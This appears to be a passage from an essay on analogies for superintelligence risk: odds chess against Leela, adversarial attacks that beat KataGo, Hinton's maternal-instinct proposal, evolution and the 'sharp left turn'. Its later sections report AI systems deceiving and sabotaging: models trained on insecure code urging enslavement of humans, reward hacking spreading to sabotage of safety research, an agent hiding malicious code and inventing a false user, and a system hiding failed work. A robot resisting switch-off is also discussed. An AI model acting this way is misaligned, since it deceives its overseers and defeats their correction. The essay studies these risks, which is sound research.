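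Carlsen would certainly lose a match against Stockfish, but the figure of one point in a hundred games shouldn't be taken literally, because we can't tell from the formula whether he would score that or one in a thousand.

### Playing without a rook

Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without a piece, link the two pools more usefully. They also test the common intuition that a large enough head start in a conflict makes an opponent's greater cleverness irrelevant.

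The Leela team has offered such games on Lichess for more than two years, and its bots had played over a million of them by December 2025. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers. In November 2025 he ran them in a stricter test at a chess club in Jerusalem, which Uri Blass, a regular on a computer chess forum, organised and partly funded. Nineteen players competed for prize money, mostly on real boards and with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on one computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the results and compares them with blitz games against some of the world's best players.

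| Leela's handicap | Time limit for the human | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Players without a title | 9, 3, 2 |
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Titled players, rated 2150 or more | 9, 5, 3 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 |

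In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31 at rook odds, or 71 percent. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points over opponents whose average rating was 2166. This gives Leela a rating of 2321 when it plays without a rook, which is the standard of a FIDE Master, a title two steps below grandmaster. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings, so the true figure may be a little higher.

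The humans who won had to play almost perfectly. Lichess scores the accuracy of a player's moves, and nobody who started a rook up beat Leela with a score below 97 percent. Some players scored 90 to 92 percent and lost. Leela kept the positions complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until its opponent made one serious mistake.

The human players' thinking time affected the results about as much as their skill. A rook's head start is worth much less to a player who has little time to think. Against top-50 grandmasters who had only a few minutes, Leela's performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem.

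Leela cannot make up for every handicap. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2400 would score evenly against it with an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 with an extra knight. With two extra knights, he thinks an established adult would need a rating of only about 2000, although this is a guess based on five games, three of them against children aged 12 or 13.

In blitz, queen-for-knight odds are close to the largest handicap Leela can overcome. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player above a certain Lichess rating who finished ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize, but even he had a losing record on his first day. He finished with 20 points to Leela's 14. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else came close.

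At the other extreme, a reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess took nine or ten attempts to beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader had learned some strategy from books and used it to trade pieces whenever possible. Trading made Leela's superhuman skill less of an advantage, because it left Leela only a handful of moves each turn, and the reader could check that each was harmless.

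The same essay warns that casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who are losing keep trying. Leela also moves fast, which tempts opponents to hurry. The Jerusalem results avoid most of these problems.

### How Leela does it

Leela's success at odds depends on more than general chess strength. An ordinary engine evaluates each move against the opponent's best reply. When it is a rook down, nearly every move loses by that measure, so it has little basis for preferring moves that would trouble a human.

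The odds bots work differently, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* and another developer. The team starts with a strong network and has it play hundreds of thousands of games a piece down against networks that imitate human players, so that it learns which good replies people are likely to miss. During a game, the search still assumes that the opponent will reply like a human. If the search runs too long, it "eventually refutes itself" and stops setting traps, because it has found the replies a perfect opponent would make. Kaufman wrote in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that these bots are much better at odds chess than any normal engine, at least against programs trained on human games.

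So the results depend on both how well Leela plays chess and how much it has learned about human error. Someone who uses odds chess to argue that a superintelligence could overcome a huge disadvantage in the real world must assume that it would have both advantages. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing might have learned a lot about human error, but a machine that was brilliant at engineering and had learned nothing about human error might do no better than the ordinary engine.

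The games also show how much a result can depend on the engine's exact goal. Leela's play is based on the assumption that anyone playing at these odds is good enough to score 50 percent, so it accepts a draw as a reasonable result when it is well behind. It therefore often allows weak players to draw by repeating moves, where a program that played harder for a win would have avoided the repetition. A spectator who knew only that Leela was much stronger would have predicted too many wins.

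### Two stones for the world's best Go player

Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, gives a similar measurement. Lee Sedol lost to an AI four games to one in 2016, and Ke Jie lost three games to none in 2017. By 2026 even Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, needed a head start against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers gave him two stones and extra time to make the match roughly equal.

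The two stones were worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. He won the deciding game by eleven and a half, according to 천's *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026).

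The Chinese report observes that human professionals believe KataGo is far better than they are, so when it starts a fight or leaves one of its own groups undefended, they assume it has already worked out what to do next. Strong players therefore avoid fights and try to hold on to their lead. This is usually sensible, but it means they might never find out if KataGo had left a group undefended by mistake.

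### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Superhuman programs do sometimes make mistakes that an opponent can exploit. The Go program KataGo appeared in 2019, and for about three years professionals and enthusiasts used it without anyone, as far as is known, exploiting its weakness. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it.

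Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead had their attacker play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its response, but had no access to the network's weights. Training started against weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever the attacker began to win.

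Their first attacker got KataGo to end the game early, at a point where a technicality of computer scoring gave the attacker more points. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all, and a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the stones.

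The new attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. More searching helped, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions before each move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker is a terrible Go player that amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A score of 97.3 percent against KataGo would put the attacker more than 600 points above KataGo, but the attacker would also have to be rated far below every amateur who beats it.

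Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Four years later, the best player in the world, playing ordinary Go, needed a two-stone head start himself.

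### Repairing the hole

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, except when KataGo searched very little. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved program, the attacker won 47 percent of 400 games with a slightly different version of the trick.

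Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more extensive defences would hold. One was KataGo's own approach after another year of training and extra examples. Another was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network KataGo used. They then trained new attackers against each of these programs.

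| Defence | Games won by a new attacker, with the defender examining 65,536 positions a move |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trick (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

All three of these attackers still captured a ring of stones, in variations no harder for a human to handle than the original. Another attacker found a completely new weakness, getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board stopped it from recapturing.

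The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker beat the arms-race program in 81 percent of games when the program searched a little, but in only 4 percent when the program searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But producing that collection would be difficult, since the attacks in their arms race took 18 times as much computing power as the defences.

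*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tried a network that combines both types, so it can relate distant parts of the board to one another. This cut an attacking program's success rate from about 70 percent to 24 percent. That is an improvement, but the earlier defences also looked good until somebody trained a new attacker against them. KataGo has kept improving since 2024, and there seems to be no published test of whether its current networks still have the weakness.

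Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot never loses because of it. They didn't prove this, though ruling out the type of network as the cause makes it more likely.

### An average with holes in it

"Superhuman" describes KataGo's average results against the opponents it normally meets, and a system with excellent average results can still do very badly in the worst case. No one could have told from KataGo's record against professionals that an amateur could beat it even after giving it nine extra stones.

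This makes the prediction that a weaker party must lose to a superintelligence less certain when that party searches for a flaw, though the prediction is still sound when they play normally. However, the people who found KataGo's flaw had big advantages. They could play as many games as they liked against a copy that didn't learn from its defeats, and they used about 14 percent as much computing power as its developers had used to train it. The developers of a dangerous AI could have similar advantages while they still controlled it, since they could test copies of it. People facing an AI that had already escaped would probably get few practice attempts, and it might fix its own flaws between them.

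A weakness in a superhuman system can also harm humans if they rely on the system, for example to guard a bank or fly aircraft.

### Off the board

Chess and Go have fixed rules. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over, as Arbital puts it. Outside a game, nobody has a complete list of the available moves. That makes a superintelligence harder to predict than an engine, but it also gives people options a chess player doesn't have, such as switching the opponent off.

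Both players can also see the whole board. In the world, a planner has to act on incomplete information, and some things are impossible to predict however clever the planner is. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather, a chaotic system in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, detailed forecasts do worse than looking up the usual weather for that time of year. If errors double every day and a half, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten doublings, or 15 days. Where outcomes depend on such details, a large capability gap may bring only a small advantage. But a planner often doesn't need the forecast, just as a builder can make a sound roof without knowing when it will rain.

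Chess also has only two players, and one's gain is the other's loss, so predicting that the engine will win is the same as predicting that you won't. Outside games, both sides can gain or both can lose, and others can join in. A club player who could copy Leela's moves against Stockfish would do far better than one playing alone. Leela scored 42.5 points out of 100 when it lost the season 28 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship to Stockfish, according to a post in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). The club player wouldn't need to understand the moves, but would have to trust that Leela was trying to help.

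Finally, programmers give a chess engine its goal, and checkmate has an exact definition. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what people want from a superintelligence, and its developers might not know what goals it had learned in training. They could still expect it to be good at achieving those goals, but they couldn't predict the result, like the spectator who doesn't know whether the engine is trying to win or lose.

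## Mothers and infants, evolution and humans: when the weaker side shapes the stronger

People shape AI, as Carlsmith pointed out, whereas ants and gorillas had no control over how humans developed. Developers choose the data they train a system on and the behaviour they reward.

Two other comparisons include this kind of shaping. A mother looks after an infant far weaker than she is because evolution gave her strong motives to do so, which suggests that a powerful mind can care about a weak one. Natural selection also favoured reproduction for millions of years, yet it produced a species that invented contraception. This suggests that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another.

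### Hinton's AI mothers

At the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI. He said companies couldn't keep AI submissive because much smarter systems would find ways round any restriction, according to Egan's CNN report, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build in such instincts technically.

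Hinton explained the idea at more length to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said evolution did a great deal to make mothers care for their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she genuinely cares about it. Developers would likewise build AI systems that care more about people than about themselves. If one of these systems turned against people, the others would have to restrain it.

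Mothers aren't the only example. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it can spread by making a dog bite other animals. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that by November 2026 Hinton was saying only that there are "not many examples in nature". Mothers are still a much more attractive model than rabid dogs, because a mother usually wants to do what her baby needs.

"Controlling" is also too strong a word. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't stop her from taking it to be vaccinated. She has almost all the power and mostly uses it for the baby's benefit. So under Hinton's proposal, people would still end up without control, like gorillas, and the aim is to make sure that the machine then treats them well.

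This is why the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects to it. She told CNN that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves "human agency". Infants normally grow up and take charge of their own lives, but people might remain in the infant's position for ever. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, said at the same conference that he would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when Li and Hinton shared a stage a year later, she insisted that AI "is a tool". If it stays one, nobody needs to give it maternal feelings. Hinton, however, proposes them for systems that have their own goals and that people can no longer overrule. Li's objection is a reason not to build such systems, but it doesn't show that they would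 be safer without the feelings.

### Why mothers care

The usual evolutionary explanation of parental care starts with kinship. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that natural selection tends to favour helping a relative when

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely related they are. For a mother and her child, r is one half. If a mother gives up one future offspring and her child has three more as a result, rB is 1.5, which is greater than C, so selection favours the sacrifice. If the child has only one more, rB is 0.5 and selection opposes it.

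Even a mother and infant have partly conflicting interests. Robert Trivers, another biologist, pointed out in 1974 that a mother is equally related to all her children, while each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. If another month of milk benefits the infant by B and harms a future sibling by C, selection favours mothers who stop when C exceeds B, and infants who keep demanding milk until C exceeds 2B. They fight about weaning when C is between B and 2B.

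A machine has no genetic relatedness to people, so nothing like Hamilton's rule would make it care about them. This difference is important, but it doesn't rule out care. Kinship explains why maternal care evolved, but a mother doesn't work out how closely she is related to a baby before caring for it. Her brain responds to what she sees and hears, and it can respond in the same way to a child who isn't hers, including one she adopts and comes to love.

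Hormones produce part of a mother's response to her young. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid newborn pups. In experiments around 1970, Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt gave such rats blood from new mothers, and the treated rats began looking after pups within about a day. Rosenblatt had already found that untreated virgin rats would also start caring for pups after living with them for about a week. Living with pups could therefore produce much the same behaviour as hormones, although only in a brain that evolution had prepared for it.

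The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the chemistry and physiology behind maternal care (TechCentral.ie, 2026). They do, but Hinton needs a machine that reliably acts for people's good, which may be possible without hormones. Training changes the connections in a neural network so that it does more of what earned a reward. Developers can reward it for noticing that someone is in trouble and helping. Nobody knows whether this can produce anything as strong and lasting as a mother's concern.

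Relying on signals can be dangerous. When a cuckoo lays an egg in a reed warbler's nest, the cuckoo chick pushes out the warblers' own eggs and then begs with a call that sounds like a whole brood of hungry chicks. The warblers keep feeding it even when it is several times their size, because it produces the signs that usually mean their young need food. Similarly, developers who train a system on signs that people are happy, such as good ratings, might get a system that produces those signs in some easier way than making people happy. Hinton made this point in the lecture that Field describes, saying that giving answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

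### How reliable are mothers?

Some critics doubt that maternal instinct exists. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* makes this objection to Hinton and quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who has called the instinct a myth. *Is maternal instinct a misogynistic myth* (2022), from the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, accuses Conaboy of ignoring biology for ideological reasons and recommends that she read the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy.

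Hrdy's work doesn't entirely support either side. She treats maternal care as a product of evolution, but it varies with a mother's circumstances. In her *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, the most obvious generalisation about infanticide and abandonment is that they become more common when women have no other form of birth control, while other risk factors vary from place to place. Hamilton's rule predicts something like this, since the cost of raising a baby depends on how much food and help the mother has and how many children she already has.

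Mothers usually care for their infants, as Hinton's analogy requires. A species can survive if some mothers abandon their babies, because there are many mothers. But humanity might have only one superintelligence, or several that came from the same training and shared its faults. Hinton's other AI mothers would be little help if the fault that made one stop caring about people also affected them. He also wants the machine to put people before itself in all circumstances, which natural selection has not achieved with mothers.

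### Would the machine switch its care off?

A superintelligence could probably rewrite its own code. Hinton told Zhao that it could remove its concern for people but wouldn't want to. He said most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts, even if doing so meant that crying would never upset them again, because they know the baby would suffer.

This is a good argument if the machine already cares about people for their own sake. It applies Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to keep its final goals. But the argument applies equally to a machine that cares about something slightly different, such as people's smiles. That machine would protect this goal from its own developers. Hinton later treated the matter as more of an open question, asking at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026 whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to change its own code,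 according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried to produce lasting care on a very small scale. The paper quotes Hinton as saying in November 2025 that work on his idea had "not really" begun. Balogh reverses the roles, making the AI the child and a neural network the mother who raises it. They live in a simulated world where people sometimes get thirsty. The child can bring them water or earn a reward by continuing its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it before serving anyone.

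Balogh first proves that if a network's goals and inputs don't depend on what happens to the people, it will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful. Care therefore has to come from outside the network's reward. In the simulation, a separate part of the child scores each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable its consequences are for the people. The child may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5. If none does, it chooses among the highest-scoring actions available.

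A softer rule that multiplied a task's value by its acceptability would fail once the child's own task became rewarding enough. Suppose bringing water is worth 3 to the child and has an acceptability score of 1, while its own task scores 0.2 because someone would go thirsty. The child would then abandon the thirsty person as soon as its own task was worth more than 15. Under Balogh's rule, it brings the water however much its own task is worth. After the mother had gone, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

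The result depends on some generous assumptions. Balogh wrote the list of harms by hand, gave the child a correct model of what its actions would do, and protected the scoring system from the child's own reward. Balogh didn't measure whether the child was more capable than its mother. Balogh also has no general result on whether a child that could remove the scoring system would choose to keep it, which is what Hinton needs to know.

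### Tame foxes

Dogs are a better comparison than mothers in one respect, because people deliberately shaped them. A few months before he proposed AI mothers, Hinton compared AI to a "cute tiger cub" that might want to kill you when it grew up, as Rogelberg (2025) recalls in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Nobody has bred tigers to be safe with people, so this comparison, like the choice between a chimpanzee and a golden retriever, leaves out the selection that developers apply to AI.

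The best evidence of what such selection can do comes from foxes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the parents by how calmly they behaved around people. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that 18 percent of cubs were eager for human contact by the tenth generation, and 35 percent by the twentieth. These cubs whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. The first foxes came from fur farms and so weren't fully wild, but the change was still fast. The researchers also produced aggressive foxes by breeding a separate line for aggression.

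Belyaev and Trut selected foxes only for their behaviour, but the tame foxes also had lower levels of stress hormones. Selecting on behaviour had changed the animals internally, which is encouraging for AI developers, who also select mainly on behaviour. But a frightened fox can't work out that pretending to be friendly would let it breed, whereas a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the equivalent. Selection would then favour good pretence as well as good motives.

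People have also always had power over dogs. An owner can lock up a dangerous dog or have a vet put it down, and it won't have puppies. Dogs are therefore tame partly because people have spent thousands of years correcting mistakes. Developers can correct today's AI systems in a similar way, but they might not be able to correct a superintelligence.

### Evolution and contraception

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky draw a much gloomier lesson from evolution. Their argument goes roughly like this:

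1. Natural selection favoured genes that got more copies of themselves into later generations.
2. It produced humans who want things that used to go along with this, such as sex, sweet food and affection.
3. Humans became intelligent enough to get these things in new ways, and now have sex with contraception and eat sweets with no calories.
4. Training also selects a system for how well it does on some measure, so the system may come to want things that merely went along with a good score.
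5. A superintelligence would have many new ways of getting what it wanted, and most of them might be bad for us.

Soares adds that the break could be sudden. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point improve very quickly across many fields, and that its good behaviour won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible, and men don't line up to donate sperm for free. So a powerful selection process can produce a mind that doesn't want what the process selected for. Whether AI training is likely to do the same depends on how similar the two processes are.

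### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks they are too different. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes how each generation of an ordinary animal species learns a great deal, in billions of small steps, and nearly all of it is lost when that generation dies. Evolution keeps only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Humans began to use language and culture to pass on what they had learned, and their abilities rose sharply. The toy model of a species that forgets half its discoveries shows how large such a gain can be.

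AI training doesn't waste learning in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump. A system keeps what it learns from one step of training to the next, and its data includes thousands of years of human culture from the start.

Pope's other objection, which Barnett quotes with approval, is to the example of contraception. No individual was trained by evolution in the ancestral environment and then misbehaved in the modern one, though people often tell the story that way. A person today has a new brain that has learned from modern surroundings since birth. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs on different data, so it isn't surprising that they turned out differently. To learn how one trained system behaves in a new situation, he thinks we should look at how people learn within a single lifetime.

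This is a strong objection to one version of the argument. Someone who grew up with ice cream and now loves it hasn't "generalised" strangely from a childhood on the savannah. But the objection doesn't change the basic observation that natural selection favoured reproduction and produced people who mostly care about other things. That is true in both ancestral and modern environments, though our ancestors had fewer ways of showing it.

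Learning within a lifetime doesn't guarantee the intended result either. Suppose parents praise a child for telling the truth and punish lying. The child may grow up to value honesty, to crave approval, or to lie only when nobody will find out. All three dispositions would have earned the same praise. Parents usually get something close to what they hoped for, which supports Pope's optimism, but they start with a child whose brain evolved for living among people.

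### The replies

*Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that Pope is denying that human history supports anyone's forecast, not using it to support his own. That seems right, and it limits what he can claim. Even if culture completely explains the human jump, AIs could still speed up their learning in some other way, for example by improving their own training.

A bolder reply to Soares and Yudkowsky is that humans are a great success by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence enormously increased the number of humans, though it could have wiped them out. If intelligent species usually stopped reproducing, we should expect to find ruined cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that died out this way.

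There are more than eight billion people, so this argument has some force. However, reliable contraception is only a few generations old. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its size, and many countries are well below that. At 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the last, and after ten generations fewer than 2 percent of the original number remain. This probably won't happen to humanity as a whole, because people who want large families will leave more descendants and the trait will spread. But that is another case where selection corrects errors over many generations, and developers may not be able to correct a superintelligence that way.

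*The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that people who could move their minds into computers would have no reason to keep their DNA, since nobody had heard of it until the last two centuries. He expects an AI's goals to be nothing like what its makers trained it for. The optimist answers that engineers routinely train systems for very specific tasks, and the systems learn to do them. She is right about the tasks, but a system can perform a task well for more than one reason, just as a child can tell the truth for more than one reason, and the reasons may matter only when the situation changes.

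### Mothers came from the same process

Hinton argues from maternal love and the pessimists from contraception, but natural selection produced both. *Biomimetic alignment* asks whether evolution has already solved something like the alignment problem, since an animal's genes somehow have to build a brain whose behaviour helps them spread.

Selection seems to have done much better at making parents love their children than at making people want more descendants. Parental love has survived farming, cities and the internet. One likely reason for the difference is that brains can recognise babies. A mother can see and hear her baby, and mothers who responded well left more surviving children. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so selection could hardly have produced a desire to spread genes.

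In this respect AI developers are in a much better position than evolution. A language model learns from human text, so it can form ideas of kindness and harm before anyone trains it to act on them. Chimpanzees and wolves had nothing like this, which seriously weakens every comparison between AI and a wild animal.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that values learned from examples might end up very close to ours. She is responding to the claim, sometimes made, that human values are fragile because leaving out one part could ruin the result. She replies that a face would also look dreadful without a nose, but image generators that learn from photographs don't leave out noses the way a child drawing from memory might. Grace accepts that her argument would fail if training produced a system that only pretended to share our values.

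Knowing what people value is also different from valuing it. A good fraudster understands what his victims hope for. The training text also contains fraudsters and much worse people, and Hinton told Zhao that developers should choose it more carefully, just as he wouldn't teach a child to read with the diaries of serial killers.

### What trained models have done

Experiments on language models now provide more direct evidence than either mothers or contraception. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect vanished when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code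 for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant's character, as well as from the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked inside models that had gone wrong in this way and found a pattern of activity that was also strong when a model read the words of morally dubious characters. They could restore good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

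MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Anthropic, found something similar in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage AI safety research in 12 percent of trials. Training it to behave well in conversation improved its behaviour there, but problems remained when it worked as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated.

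Soares and Yudkowsky are right that a system can learn something its trainers didn't intend. Nobody rewarded these models for sabotage or for wanting to enslave people. But what they learned looked like the behaviour of a bad person rather than a random goal unconnected to human life, and the researchers could often change it by changing what the training implied. This fits Pope's view that the details of the training data matter more than any general lesson from evolution.

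The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would say that there is no person there, good or bad. He calls language models "interactive fiction" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). This describes some of the findings fairly well, but it isn't much comfort, because a model that is only playing a villain can still do real damage if it has access to real email accounts. In the lecture that Field covered, Paul Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent then hid what it had done and created a false user to persuade the software's maintainers that its request was reasonable.

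In an interview quoted by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton attributes such behaviour to today's systems caring mainly about achieving whatever goal people give them, and not about our well-being. He also thought that a really smart AI told to reduce carbon dioxide would understand that people didn't want it to get rid of them. So greater intelligence may prevent some misunderstandings, but the AI still has to care what people meant.

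### Who does the selecting?

Barnett expects AIs to grow up among people and share many of their concepts. Hinton has called them "alien beings", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The experiments suggest that both descriptions are incomplete. Current models have learned a great deal from people, including how to be kind and how to cheat, but a small change in training can make them behave in ways that would be very strange in a person, such as recommending slavery after learning to write insecure code.

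Barnett and Hinton also disagree about what competition will select for. Barnett thinks customers will want systems they can trust. Hinton compares the race between AI companies to fighting between bands of chimpanzees, which he thinks made our ancestors loyal to their own group and nasty to others. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton told a New York audience that a race to build the smartest AI would lead to beings that "aren't nice" to us.

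Customers can only select for what they notice. Suppose one assistant admits it couldn't finish a job, while another hides the failure well enough that nobody finds out for a year. Most customers would prefer the second, and its maker would have more money to train the next assistant.

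## Idle geniuses and ambitious rulers: whether it would want to do much at all

A very intelligent AI system might not want to do much, even though developers select systems for doing useful work. Maciej Cegłowski gives an example in the Idle Words talk where he imagined Hawking and his cat. The smartest person he ever met was a roommate who, by his account, did nothing but lie around smoking cannabis and playing the video game *World of Warcraft*. He concludes that an AI might not do much either, except persuade people to bring it brownies.

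A single lazy genius refutes the idea that intelligence always brings ambition. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also implies that the idea is false. But one example is poor evidence about what a machine would probably do, since another genius may be very ambitious.

Other people picture a machine that wants to rule. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks they are projecting the psychology of domineering men onto the idea of intelligence. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 2019. They wrote that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals whose ancestors had to compete, a history no AI has, and that intelligence can exist without that drive.

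### Wanting power without enjoying it

Pinker, Zador and LeCun have a good objection to anyone who expects a machine to enjoy ruling people, but it doesn't affect the argument from instrumental convergence, which assumes no such enjoyment. Bostrom regrets that Omohundro, who developed the idea before him, used the word "drives", because it suggests an urge that the machine has to resist. He instead compares pursuing an instrumental goal to filling in a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do it, but most people do it because they would otherwise get into trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

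Stuart Russell points out that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so a robot sent for coffee would have a reason to stop someone switching it off, even if it had no fear of death. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that this reason lasts only as long as the errand. A system that had to keep a city supplied with coffee for a century would have a reason to stay switched on for that long, and to acquire money and land.

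Venkatesh Rao's essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, published in Contraptions, takes the charge of projection further. Rao thinks people take the vague words they use for their own minds, such as "intelligence" and "intention", add "super", and frighten themselves with the result. He jokes that a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead. But a timetable does nothing when a bus breaks down, whereas the coffee argument applies to a system that makes a new plan when something blocks the old one. Engineers can check whether a system does this without settling what intentions are.

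The argument applies to idle machines too. The roommate needed electricity, an internet connection and somewhere to live. A superintelligence that only wanted to play games would need a computer to play them on, and would have some reason to stop people from turning it off. It might leave people alone if nobody tried to.

### Poems about paperclips

Cegłowski also doubts that a complex mind would have a simple goal. He thinks an AI supposedly devoted to making paperclips would probably spend its time writing poems about them or arguing about them online.

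MIRI answered him in 2017 with the example of a corporation that tries to maximise its value, a simple goal that takes a great deal of complicated planning to pursue. An agent that scores plans by how many paperclips it expects them to produce will choose building a factory over writing a poem, and even an eloquent defence of poetry need not change either score.

This shows that a single-minded superintelligence is possible, but not that developers would build one. MIRI addresses that question more directly in its reply to the roommate example. It grants that humans aren't maximisers, which suggests that engineers might be able to build machines with limited ambitions too. But it doesn't expect them to do so by default, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". Economics, game theory and AI rely on mathematical descriptions of an agent that gets as much as possible of something,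 and nobody has an equally simple formula for an agent that does a reasonable amount and then stops.

Developers also make money from systems that solve more problems, faster and more reliably, and there is no similar market for a machine that only plays *World of Warcraft*.

The point about money has held up better than the point about mathematics. Developers of language models don't write a goal as a formula, and a user can tell a model in ordinary words to spend an hour on a problem and then stop. But customers will still pay more for a system that keeps going when a task turns out to be difficult. A model with the roommate's habits would do badly in training, and its developers would change or replace it. This makes an idle superintelligence unlikely as a product, though it doesn't show what a system would do once nobody could correct it.

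### Why people take time off

People stop working partly because they get tired, which usually makes each extra hour more unpleasant and less productive than the last. They would stop even if they never got tired, because as they work more, extra money becomes less valuable to them and their remaining free time becomes more valuable.

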